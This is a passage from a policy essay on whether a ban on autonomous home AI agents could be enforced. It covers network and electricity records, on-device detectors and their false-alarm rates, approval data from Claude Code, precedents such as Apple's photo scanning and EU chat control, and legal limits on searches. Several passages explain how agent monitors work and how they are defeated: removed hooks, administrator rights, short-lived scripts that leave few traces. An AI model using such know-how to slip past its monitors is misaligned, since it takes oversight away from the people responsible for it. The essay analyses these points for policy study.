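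An enforcer of an autonomy ban would need readings at much shorter intervals to have any hope of recognising inference, and would be collecting them to find offenders. Under the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, it would very likely need a warrant for each home, and therefore a reason to suspect that home in advance. However, the decision binds federal courts in only three states, and it concerned a government-owned utility.

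Private companies hold most internet records and many electricity records. American police have often obtained such records without a warrant under the third-party doctrine, by which people give up some privacy in what they knowingly share with a business. In June 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case in which police had asked Google for the locations of phones near a crime. The court held that even short-term surveillance of people's movements through such data is a search (Crocker and Lynch, *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, 2026). The vote was 6–3 (SC Media, *Supreme Court limits geofence search warrants, bolsters privacy rights*, 2026), and police can still obtain the data with a suitably narrow warrant.

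Lower courts have begun to apply *Chatrie* to other bulk records. In October, a federal judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a network of licence plate cameras, describing such searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). That ruling does not bind other courts, and neither it nor *Chatrie* was about internet traffic or electricity. Still, a government that asked every internet provider for signs of home agents could expect a serious legal challenge in the United States. Some other countries have much more permissive rules.

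### Suspects and whole populations

All these records are more useful against someone investigators already suspect. Suppose a bank reports a fraud that an agent seems to have committed, and the bank's logs lead to a home address. A record of a model download, months of heavy overnight electricity use and bursts of traffic to the victims' websites could together persuade a judge to let officers examine the computer. Each record could have an innocent explanation, but it is less likely that all of them do. In the investigation of Kyllo, utility bills were likewise one piece of evidence among several.

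Mass detection is harder because lawful users would outnumber offenders. In the earlier example, 50,000 people in the United States ran unapproved agents, among about 75 million AI-capable machines. A detector that caught 90% of those agents and wrongly flagged 1% of the other machines would produce 45,000 correct flags and about 750,000 wrong ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 75,000 wrong flags. If the detector ran every day at the 1% rate and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of all lawful machines within a month. Real mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same households, as they did on heavy users of electricity in Sacramento.

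The 1% figure is also generous, because the traffic studies did not test their methods on ordinary homes and mostly examined connections to cloud models, which a local agent never makes. Research agents seem the most likely to be detectable in bulk because they visit so many sites, but someone would first have to measure how many ordinary households produce similar traffic.

Scanning for open servers is the only method that already works across the whole internet, and it identifies Ollama fairly directly. It could support a narrow rule, such as a duty to secure any model server that strangers can reach. It could not enforce an autonomy ban, because it finds servers whether or not an agent uses them and misses computers that accept no outside connections. Electricity records could produce a list of homes with enough continuous load for a server with several graphics cards, but the list would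 also include many homes with electric heating. None of these records gives an enforcer reason to suspect a home where an agent answers email using one graphics card.

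## What monitoring software on the device would have to recognise

Monitoring software on a computer could record things that an internet provider or electricity company cannot see, such as the files on the disk, the programs running and the actions they take. To show that someone had broken an autonomy ban, an enforcer would need to establish that a model was on the computer, that it was running, that it was choosing actions that a program then carried out, and that no person had approved those actions. Each of these takes more intrusive monitoring to establish than the one before it.

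| Question | Evidence on the computer | What the software has to read | Lawful activity that could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a model file present? | Large files in known model formats | File names, types and sizes | A browser with a built-in model |
| Is a model running? | Model software, memory use, load on the graphics chip | Which programs run, when, and how they started | A chatbot or translation program |
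| Is it choosing and carrying out actions? | Tool calls, commands, changes to files | The model's output and the results of each action | A script with fixed steps that uses a model for one of them |
| Did a person approve them? | Clicks, key presses, approval messages | What the user saw and did | An agent whose user approved the whole plan in advance |

### Finding a model and seeing it run

Model files are the easiest thing to find, because they are large and often have a model format's file extension. One common format is GGUF, which Splunk's *From Discovery to Defense* links to Ollama and a similar program, LM Studio.

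Many people have a model on their computer that they didn't choose to install. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff found that Google's Chrome browser downloads a 4 GB file of weights for Gemini Nano, a small language model. An Engadget reporter found the same file on a Mac (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome silently downloads 4GB AI model to your device without permission*, Chrome downloads the file automatically on computers that meet certain hardware requirements and may download it again if the user deletes it. A search for model files would flag these people along with everyone who runs a local chatbot, even though owning a model would be legal under the ban.

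Software can check the names of active programs to find out whether a model is running. Splunk's *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution*, a search rule for company security teams, looks for 11 program names and for certain words in the commands that start programs. One of the programs is called Jan, and the rule matches any command that mentions a folder named "jan", so opening a file in a folder of January invoices could trigger it. The rule ignores about fifty common programs, including Excel, Word and Adobe Acrobat, presumably to avoid such mistakes. Splunk warns that programmers, hobbyists and ordinary applications with a built-in model can cause false alarms, and it leaves the rule switched off by default.

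Other evidence is harder to confuse with ordinary work such as January invoices. The security company Spektion, in *Local inference is the blind spot in AI security tooling* (2026), notes that software on the machine can observe a program loading weight files and occupying the graphics chip. A program that loads a 15 GB model file and then keeps the chip busy in bursts is very probably running a local model. Collecting this evidence means keeping a continuous record of what people run on their computers. Canale and Soulis's detector records only the names of AI tools, once an hour, but they acknowledge that even this produces a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

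None of this distinguishes a chatbot from an agent. The same weights can be used for both, and the chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is writing a poem or an instruction to send an email.

### Reading what the model does

Agent Detector, which Canale and Soulis built for Windows computers, marks a program as a probable agent if it communicates with a model and has also started a command shell, a program that carries out typed commands. This rule avoids flagging ordinary automation scripts, which run commands but don't use a model.

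The rule can still miss agents and flag programs that aren't agents. The inbox agent doesn't need a command shell, because its tools can read and send messages from within the agent program. Agent Detector might report model use, but the rule would not identify an agent. A backup script that runs fixed commands and uses a local model to summarise the log would match the rule, even though the model chose none of the commands.

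To tell these two apart, the software would have to check whether the model's output determined what happened next. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a security product for organisations, can already inspect the necessary material, which is the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and the tool's response. This feature, still in preview, is meant to catch prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of an agent. On a computer running the inbox agent, the same access would let the software read the owner's instructions, every message the agent opened and every reply it wrote.

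This inspection also depends on the agent's developer, because it works through hooks, which are points where an agent program lets other software examine what it is about to do. Microsoft lists two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, both tools for programmers. Pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* explains that without hooks, Defender can still observe what happens on the computer afterwards, but with less context. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home can remove its hooks as easily as its approval step.

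### Checking that a person approved

A recorded click on "approve" is weak evidence of human oversight. Agent Detector shows users a notice about company policy and records when they accept it. Canale and Soulis warn that this record proves only that some program ran under the user's identity, not that anyone read the notice. A record of approvals on a home computer would have the same weakness.

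Even when a person does click to approve an action, they may not have thought about it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so people seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A ban that required approval for every action might therefore produce less oversight than one that required approval for each plan.

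Many users skip individual approvals. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. A strict autonomy ban would also have to reject automated permission checks, because software approves the action instead of a person.

To show that someone had made a real decision, monitoring software would have to record what was on the screen and what the person did in response. It would then collect as much information about the person's work as about the AI's.

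*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, quotes a software engineer who thinks it is "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people. Because agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as people, the engineer recommends looking for suspicious behaviour, whoever is responsible. That works well for hacking and fraud, which are illegal whether a person or an agent does them. It doesn't help with an autonomy ban, because answering an email would be illegal only if no person had approved the reply.

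### Three borderline cases

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent. The company receives every request that its customers' programs send to its models, but it cannot reliably group those requests into sessions of agent activity. Software on the device could observe the whole program, but the law would still have to specify which programs were illegal.

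Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a faulty login page, and the assistant edits files and runs tests for an hour before asking whether to continue. The assistant would break a ban that required approval for every action, but not one that required approval once an hour. An hourly rule would also allow nearly all the Claude Code use that Anthropic measured. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds between a user's instruction and its next stop, and in early January 2026 only about one in a thousand of these stretches lasted longer than 45 minutes. Experienced users had switched off approval for individual actions in more than 40% of their sessions, but an hourly rule would have allowed most of those sessions too.

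A timer would be easy to check, but it would not show whether the assistant had kept to the work the programmer approved. The assistant might repair the login page in ten minutes and spend the next fifty rewriting the code that handles payments. To decide whether the programmer had approved the payment changes, an enforcer would have to read both the original request and the code.

Monitoring software would also have to distinguish autonomous agents from ordinary automation. Suppose a shopkeeper's script runs every night, opens each new invoice, uses a local model to extract the date and amount, and renames the file. The script fixes the order of the steps, so the model is not pursuing a goal. A neighbour's agent has the instruction "keep my invoices in order", and its model chooses each night to open, read and rename the same kinds of files. The two computers could show identical activity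 for weeks, until an unusual invoice arrives and the neighbour's agent does something new. To tell them apart before then, the enforcer would have to read the programs and work out whether the model could have chosen a different step.

Someone who cannot use a keyboard might control a computer by voice. When they say "tell Anna I'm free on Thursday", a local model finds Anna's message, checks the calendar, writes a reply and sends it, without anyone approving each step. Most people would probably say that the user is in control, and asking for approval at every step could make the program unusable. A law could exempt accessibility software, but then an enforcer would have to check who was entitled to use it, or accept that anyone could.

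Lawmakers could write a precise rule for each of these cases, for example by prohibiting only programs in which the model chooses freely among several tools and can send something to another person without asking. But the monitoring software would have to check each added condition, and most of the conditions depend on the contents of programs, instructions or messages.

### How companies look for AI on staff computers

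Employers already run software that looks for local AI. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint can list supported agents on an organisation's enrolled Windows computers and identify each agent's user. The preview version recognises 23 named products, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Desktop, Ollama Desktop and the personal agent OpenClaw. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, the analyst Miller (2026) calls the range of agents that Defender helps protect "narrow but important" and notes that organisations need a particular paid licence. The security company CrowdStrike offers a similar inventory of AI software on staff machines.

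A company can use these tools to find out which popular products its staff have installed, but a list of products doesn't cover an agent that someone wrote in an afternoon. Canale and Soulis compared the traces that commercial and home-made agents left on one computer. Claude Code left an installed program, settings folders and a history of recent projects, which would remain after it stopped running. An agent written as a short Python script left only a network connection and a command shell, and both disappeared when it stopped. An investigator with a warrant could therefore learn much more from a computer that had run a commercial agent than from one that had run a home-made script.

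Canale and Soulis also provide one of the few published measurements of accuracy. They wrote 12 small test agents and ran them on a laptop alongside nine lawful tasks, such as installing software packages. Three of the lawful tasks each behaved in the same way as one of the agents. The table gives the majority result from five runs.

| Detection method | Agents flagged, out of 12 | Lawful tasks flagged, out of 9 |
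|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI products | 0 | 0 |
| A script or similar program with an internet connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an internet connection and a command shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The behaviour-based methods flagged all three twins. The broadest also flagged a popular code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays the Windows desktop. Agent Detector did better because it checked whether a program was using a known AI service or a local model.

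Agent Detector's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on home computers. Canale and Soulis were testing their own tool, after correcting mistakes found in earlier runs. Their scans began seconds after each agent started, when the evidence was freshest. In 40 scans of an agent that worked in short bursts at random moments, the tool reported it only 15 times. None of the 12 agents used a real local model, though one used a program that imitated one.

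None of the nine lawful tasks in the test used a model and then ran fixed commands, as the backup script does. The results therefore don't show whether Agent Detector can distinguish such a script from an agent, which is the distinction that matters most for an autonomy ban. Zero false alarms in nine lawful tasks is also statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about a third.

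Monitoring needs little computing power. A scan took about 0.15 seconds, and hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day. The serious burdens of a national scheme would be intrusion, mistakes and the people needed to investigate alarms.

### Why employers have an easier task

An employer can forbid every AI tool it has not approved, so finding one is enough to show that someone broke the rule, whether or not the tool is an agent. A government that wanted to keep chatbots legal would also have to determine what each program was doing.

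The employer also owns the computers and can control what staff install on them. It can remove a forbidden program, withdraw administrator rights and investigate a machine that stops reporting. On a private computer, the owner normally has those powers. Canale and Soulis's design excludes personal devices that no organisation manages, and they say that a determined user with administrator rights can defeat a detector of this kind.

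Even employers face legal limits on such monitoring. Canale and Soulis explain that under European data protection law, a company would typically justify it by its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Public authorities cannot use that justification for their official tasks, so a government would need a different legal basis. In France, a company with at least fifty employees must inform and consult its works council before introducing technology that can monitor staff. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive, even at work.

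Employees can also keep personal files off a company laptop, but they have no other machine for the family messages, medical letters and bank records on their own computers. Compulsory monitoring software on private devices would need a much stronger justification than an employer's wish to know which tools its staff use.

### How many alarms would be right

Even with access to the device, an enforcer would face far more lawful users than offenders. The following illustration again uses 75 million AI-capable computers, but assumes that one in a thousand, or 75,000, runs a forbidden agent. It also assumes that the monitoring software has a 99% chance of flagging each of those computers, which is much better than anyone has demonstrated on home devices.

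The share of alarms that are right is:

share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

The software would correctly flag about 74,000 computers. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of lawful computers, it would produce about 749,000 false alarms, and only 9% of all alarms would be correct.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
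|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74,250 | 749,250 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 74,250 | 74,925 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 74,250 | 7,493 | 91% |

At the 1% rate, if each alarm took an investigator two hours to check, checking them all would take about 900 full-time staff a year. They would spend most of their time examining the computers of people who had done nothing wrong. The false alarms would also fall more heavily on some users than on others. If a tenth of the computers ran local AI lawfully and all the false alarms fell on them, the software would flag one lawful user in ten.

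A false-positive rate of 0.01% would make the alarms much more useful, but confirming it would take a very large test. As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 3 ÷ *n*. An enforcer would therefore need to test the software on about 30,000 different lawful setups, with no false alarms, to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.01%. Canale and Soulis used nine lawful tasks on one laptop, and they propose a field study on more computers as the next step.

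The rate in the illustration also covers the whole period of enforcement rather than a single scan. Software that scanned every hour would check each computer 8,760 times a year. If its mistakes were random, it could make only about one mistake in every 88 million scans to keep the yearly rate at 0.01%.

The alarms would also become less reliable if the ban worked. If only one computer in ten thousand ran a forbidden agent, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would make half the alarms wrong.

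### Controls that depend on a provider

Monitoring AI use is much more practical when a company hosts the model. Of the 20 inference controls on Ansari's list, six record what an AI service does, seven help show that such records are trustworthy, and seven restrict what the service can do. Fifteen count as "currently deployable" because commercial technology already supports them. Of the other five, two could be ready in two or three years, two need more research and one is speculative.

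A rating of "currently deployable" doesn't mean the control would satisfy a regulator or withstand a determined opponent. Ansari based the ratings on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second person rated seven of the controls, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

Since the ratings leave out home computers, the last column of the table extends some of the controls to a privately owned device.

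| Control | Ansari's rating | What would happen on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | Currently deployable | No provider keeps a count |
| Linking requests to a customer's account | Currently deployable | The user needs no account |
| Inspecting the model's written reasoning | Currently deployable | The text is on the device, but it may reveal the user's private work |
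| Rules on which actions an agent may take | Currently deployable | The owner can change the rules |
| Suspending a user or a model | Currently deployable | No company can switch off the user's copy |
| Proving which model ran inside a protected part of a chip | Near-term | It would depend on what consumer chips can do |

Ansari also rates the 20 controls against different kinds of opponent. Thirteen are adequate against an ordinary user of a hosted service who has few resources. None is adequate against a state that operates its own AI service, mainly because such a service can run outside the commercial platforms that apply the controls. A home user has far fewer resources than a state but can also do without a provider, so the rating for ordinary users of hosted services is a poor guide to how well the controls would work at home.

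Ansari writes that local AI on an independent machine has "no shared monitoring substrate at all" and turns to hardware controls instead. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual queries would be legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. That warning concerns companies that already receive the queries, whereas a government would first have to create access to queries on a home computer.

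### Who would install the software

The most practical way to reach most home computers would be for Microsoft and Apple to add monitoring software to Windows and macOS in an update. A government could also require the developers of agent programs to build in hooks for monitoring, but that would miss programs people wrote themselves. An app that people installed voluntarily would mostly monitor those who intended to obey the law.

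No single company controls every copy of an open-source operating system such as Linux. Canale and Soulis expect that their detection method could work on Linux, although Linux keeps weaker records of which programs have run. The greater difficulty is that anyone may change the system's code, which would include a required monitor. A government could order companies that distribute Linux to include one, but volunteers in many countries also produce versions of Linux.

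Exempting Linux would leave unmonitored many of the programmers and small servers best able to run strong agents. Prohibiting unapproved versions of Linux would restrict people who use it for reasons unrelated to AI, and enforcing the prohibition would probably require attestation by the computer's chip.

Compulsory monitoring would also create a new target for attackers. Agent Detector runs with some of the highest privileges on a Windows computer and reads parts of other programs' memory, which may contain secret keys for AI services. Canale and Soulis designed it to discard those keys and never read the contents of prompts or files. Software that enforced an autonomy ban could not work within those limits, because it would need to examine instructions, tool calls and approvals. An attacker who took control of this software could read, and perhaps change, that material on millions of computers.

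A mistake by the monitoring software's developer could affect many devices at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's customers could switch to a competitor, but if monitoring were compulsory, people could not remove a monitor they considered unsafe.

A government could reduce the risk by having the software analyse everything on the device and report only suspected violations. This would avoid a central collection of everyone's messages and prompts. But the software would still need access to them, and an investigator checking an alarm would usually have to read that user's messages and prompts too.

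## Precedents for compulsory checks on personal devices

Apple once planned a system like this, in which the phone would check its owner's files for illegal photographs and report only suspected offences, but dropped it before any customer used it. Since then, lawmakers and courts have dealt with several other duties that affect personal devices. Each resembles part of what an autonomy ban would need, although none required software to judge whether a program was pursuing a goal.

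### Matching photographs on a phone

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Child-protection organisations would supply fingerprints of images they had confirmed as illegal. A neural network on the phone, called NeuralHash, would turn each photo into a fingerprint that stayed the same if someone resized or slightly recoloured the picture. The phone would compare this fingerprint with the supplied ones, using cryptography that hid the result from the phone's owner, and send the encrypted result to Apple.

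Apple could read the results only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at copies of the matching images. If the images were illegal, Apple would close the account and send a report to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases.

The threshold of 30 made false accusations extremely unlikely, provided that the errors were independent. If a photo library produces a small average number of false matches, λ, then:

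chance of at least *t* false matches ≈ λᵗ ÷ *t*!

If one innocent photo in a million matched by accident, a higher rate than Apple found in its tests, someone with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average. The chance of having 30 or more would be less than one in 10⁶⁰. Apple promised only that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

A threshold would do much less for an agent detector, because the detector's errors would not be independent. A backup script that looks like an agent one day will look like one the next, so 30 alarms about it are hardly better evidence than one. Apple could not fully rely on independence either, since an attacker might create innocent-looking images that matched. Within weeks, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said a second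 check on its servers would catch such fakes.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson and 13 other security researchers objected to the whole approach, which they call client-side scanning. A phone that can search for one list of images can search for another, and its owner can't see what is on the list because it is encrypted. Police normally need a suspect before they tap a phone, but this method checks everyone. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises their argument as a claim that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

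Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Erik Neuenschwander, a privacy director at the company, later wrote that such scanning would give data thieves new openings and could lead to demands to search for other material.

Apple's plan covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone could avoid it by turning off uploads. Monitoring for agents under an autonomy ban would have to be broader, covering activity that never leaves the computer.

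### From known images to suspicious conduct

The European Union has been arguing over a similar duty since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse. The proposal would have let authorities order messaging services to look for abuse, even in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A service can't scan such messages on its own servers, so it would have had to scan them on users' devices.

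In November 2025, the member states dropped the explicit duty to scan from their version of the law. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a critic who thought the new version would still put pressure on services by rewarding those that scanned "voluntarily". By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. The next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. An interim regulation allows companies to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

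The remaining dispute is about what companies may search for and whom they may check. At least nine governments want to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament would allow searches only for known images and only among specific users. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament also insists on a judge's approval, while the Commission and the member states disagree.

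The case for scanning is strong. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2024, nearly all from online companies, and a match can lead police to an offender whom no one had reported. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, describes the matching of known images as effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. In the EU talks, Spain's representative said civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Matching can't find new images or detect grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust. A coalition of child-rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for detecting grooming as well.

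Detecting grooming is much harder than matching images. In its 2022 impact assessment, the Commission put the error rate of PhotoDNA, a widely used matching program, at no more than one in 50 billion. It also reported that human reviewers would reject about 12 of every 100 conversations flagged by a Microsoft tool for detecting grooming. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all images checked and the second is a share of flagged conversations, but they reflect a real difference between the tasks. A known image is illegal whoever has it, while a message asking a child whether their parents are home could be an innocent question from a relative.

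An agent detector would face the same problem as a grooming detector, since each step can be innocent and the software has to judge the purpose of the whole sequence. Its alarms would also be harder to check, because the text of an email does not show whether anyone approved it, whereas someone who reads a flagged conversation can often recognise grooming from the words.

### Software required by governments

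In 2009, China's industry ministry ordered manufacturers to supply every new PC with Green Dam, a program that blocked pornography and some political content. Researchers at the University of Michigan found flaws that would have let any website a user visited take control of the computer. The ministry postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect, and later limited it to places such as schools and internet cafés.

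From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region of China with a large Muslim population, made residents install a phone app that compared the phone's files with a list of forbidden ones. Police also searched phones at checkpoints. In 2023, Human Rights Watch reported that police in the regional capital had carried out nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in nine months and found matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. More than half of the matching files that the organisation analysed were common religious material.

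Xinjiang is clear evidence that a government with enough police and few legal restraints can impose such checks. It is much weaker evidence that they could enforce an autonomy ban, because the software only had to match files. It also supports the concern that a list can grow beyond its official purpose, which in Xinjiang was to find violent and terrorist material.

Governments can control software more easily on computers they own, because they can forbid a program there as any other employer can. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install the personal agent OpenClaw on office computers. The warnings were about security and did not amount to a general ban on agents. At about the same time, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies for businesses that used OpenClaw.

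### Age signals and printed guns

A government can order manufacturers to build a function into their products instead of running the monitoring itself. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operating systems to request the user's age during account setup. The system then sends apps the user's age bracket, which is one of four. Users don't have to show an identity document, and the operating system doesn't have to examine what they do.

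*Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories* (Holwerda, 2026) reports that Microsoft has announced a Windows function that passes age information to apps. Large companies can therefore add a required signal to most home computers fairly quickly. An equivalent for AI might make an operating system report that the user has declared that an agent is running. As with the age signal, the report would be only as reliable as the user's answer.

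Open-source developers objected that the law did not suit systems that volunteers write and anyone can change. In August 2026, California's legislature passed AB 1856, an amendment that exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence allowing others to copy, modify and redistribute it. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that Microsoft and Google also distribute open-source software, so they could try to claim the exemption for Windows and Android. At the end of August, no court had settled the question and the bill had not yet reached the governor.

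Exempting Linux weakens an age law only slightly, because most children use phones and computers with commercial operating systems. It would weaken an autonomy ban far more, because many of the people best able to run strong agents use Linux.

3D printers raise the question of how a machine can recognise a forbidden purpose. New York was the first state to require printers to block the printing of guns, according to Mir's *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026), though its rules had not taken effect by July. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* mentions similar bills in Washington and Colorado. Governor Newsom signed California's version, AB 2047, on 26 September. Its supporters argue that police in the state are finding more and more printed guns and illegal gun parts (Everytown, *LEADING THE WAY*, 2026).

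The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047*, would require a printer to evaluate each design file and refuse any that would produce a firearm or a device for turning a gun into a machine gun. But the requirement takes effect only if someone can show that such screening is feasible. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published a suitable standard. If it has, the department gets up to 24 months to write rules, and the restriction on sales begins a year later. A standard published in mid-2027 could take until mid-2030 to affect what shops sell. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

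Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that no standard will ever appear. He argues that gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts, and that a gun designer could make a weapon look like a hand drill. He writes for the 3D-printing trade press and strongly opposes the law. His prediction is probably too confident, since a printer could at least recognise exact copies of known gun designs. But he has a good objection to software that has to infer what an unfamiliar part is for, and an agent detector would have to make the same kind of inference.

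Software that checks print jobs has one large advantage over an agent detector, because a printer receives the whole design before it starts. The software can examine the file once and refuse to print it, whereas an agent has no complete plan to examine in advance.

An earlier draft of the bill would have made it a crime for printer owners to disable or bypass the blocking system. EFF argued that this would effectively criminalise the use of open-source firmware, the software that controls a printer. According to an analysis by the California Legislature as the bill progressed, there were options for making the checks compatible with open-source designs, and the state would not demand a perfect success rate. The enacted text contains neither the crime nor any provision for open-source firmware. It regulates sales, so someone who buys a compliant printer and replaces its firmware does not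 break this law, although making an illegal gun remains a crime.

The law also does not require owners to change the printers they already have, though on a literal reading it would eventually stop them from selling those printers second-hand. A ban on autonomous AI that worked the same way would affect new computers first and leave existing gaming cards and downloaded weights in use for years.

### Laws that people can break unseen

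Copyright law has long forbidden copying that copyright owners rarely see. Moody (2026) argues in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* that local AI makes such copying even harder to police. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive relies on a few large platforms to control what people share, but someone who generates pictures of a protected character on a laptop does not need a platform, pays no fee per request and shares no data with an AI company. Moody concludes that there is no easy way to police this.

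He may well be right about detection, but a law can change behaviour without detecting most violations. Between 2003 and 2008, the American record industry sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people for sharing music online. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% late that year, after the first wave of lawsuits. Some people may have stopped admitting it, and downloading later recovered, but the drop is still reasonable evidence that a small chance of a large penalty can deter people, at least for a while.

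A simple model of deterrence multiplies the two:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × size of the penalty

Suppose 50,000 people ran unapproved agents, and investigators caught 500 of them each year and fined each one $5,000. The expected penalty would be $50 per person a year, which is less than many people would pay for an agent that handled their email. Deterrence could be stronger than this suggests, because many people obey laws they could safely break and most overestimate rare but frightening risks. It could also be weaker, since criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity.

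The music industry could also find offenders without looking inside anyone's computer, because file-sharing programs showed the internet addresses of people who offered songs to strangers. An enforcer of an autonomy ban would lack this kind of evidence, just as the industry had no comparable way to catch someone who copied a friend's CD at home.

Germany faced the problem of home copying in the 1960s, when tape recorders became common. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, wanted shops to note the identity of everyone who bought one. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this demand in 1964, partly because checking how buyers used their recorders would intrude on the home. The 1965 copyright law allowed private copying and put a levy on recorders to compensate musicians. A levy could make up for lost income, but a levy on graphics cards would not prevent harm done by an agent.

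Partial enforcement works better against organisations than against individuals. A company that used unapproved agents would leave evidence in invoices, contracts and emails, and its staff could report it. The software industry has enforced its licences through a trade group that offers rewards to employees who report illegal copies at work. A government could similarly deter most businesses from using forbidden agents without monitoring anyone's home, even if many hobbyists ignored the ban.

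### Limits set by courts

Enforcement that begins with a tip or a complaint also fits more easily with the law on searches. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, with an exception for emergencies. The justices reasoned that a phone can hold years of messages, photos and records, and that searching it may reveal more than searching the owner's house.

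*Riley* concerned police officers searching one suspect's phone, so it does not directly settle whether a government could require monitoring software on every computer. Courts allow some checks without individual suspicion, such as roadside stops for drunk drivers. But in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected checkpoints for finding drugs because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. A government would have to argue that looking for AI agents was more like preventing road accidents than finding drugs. The court decisions on electricity data and thermal imaging would make that argument difficult for computers inside a home.

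Making private companies do the searching might not avoid the Fourth Amendment's limits. American law requires online companies to report child abuse images they find, but expressly does not require them to search for such images. If the law required them to search, courts could treat the companies as agents of the government and apply those limits to their scans. The same reasoning could apply to Microsoft or Apple if Congress ordered them to search personal devices for AI agents.

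Under European law, an interference with private life must have a clear legal basis, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to a Russian law on encrypted messages. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging app Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do so without weakening encryption for all its users. The court found that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate where it would weaken encryption for everyone, and noted that police had other ways to investigate suspects.

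Compulsory monitoring of agents need not break encryption, since it could read messages before the computer encrypts them. But like message scanning, it would affect the whole population to catch a few people. An enforcer would have to show that the monitoring could find a useful share of forbidden agents, that less intrusive methods would not be enough, and that the benefit justified access to everyone's private activity. The false alarms calculated for home monitoring would greatly weaken the case for it. The scanning dispute suggests that proportionality would be hard to show even if the tool were much more accurate and the crime were grave. A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft said that the Commission's own assessment gave no clear answer on whether mass scanning was proportionate, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports.

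Some laws include these limits in the duty itself. India can require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, but only by order of a court or another competent authority, for serious offences, and when less intrusive means would not work. The service does not have to disclose the message's content.

The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted bulk measures in exceptional cases. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments to order the general retention of phone and internet records during a serious threat to national security. The threat must be genuine and present or foreseeable, and the order must be temporary and open to review by a court or independent body. The ruling covered records of who communicated with whom, when and where, which reveal less than the contents of a computer. Still, a government that could show home agents posed a threat of this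 kind would have a much stronger case than one that only wanted to enforce a general ban.

### Catastrophic risk as a justification

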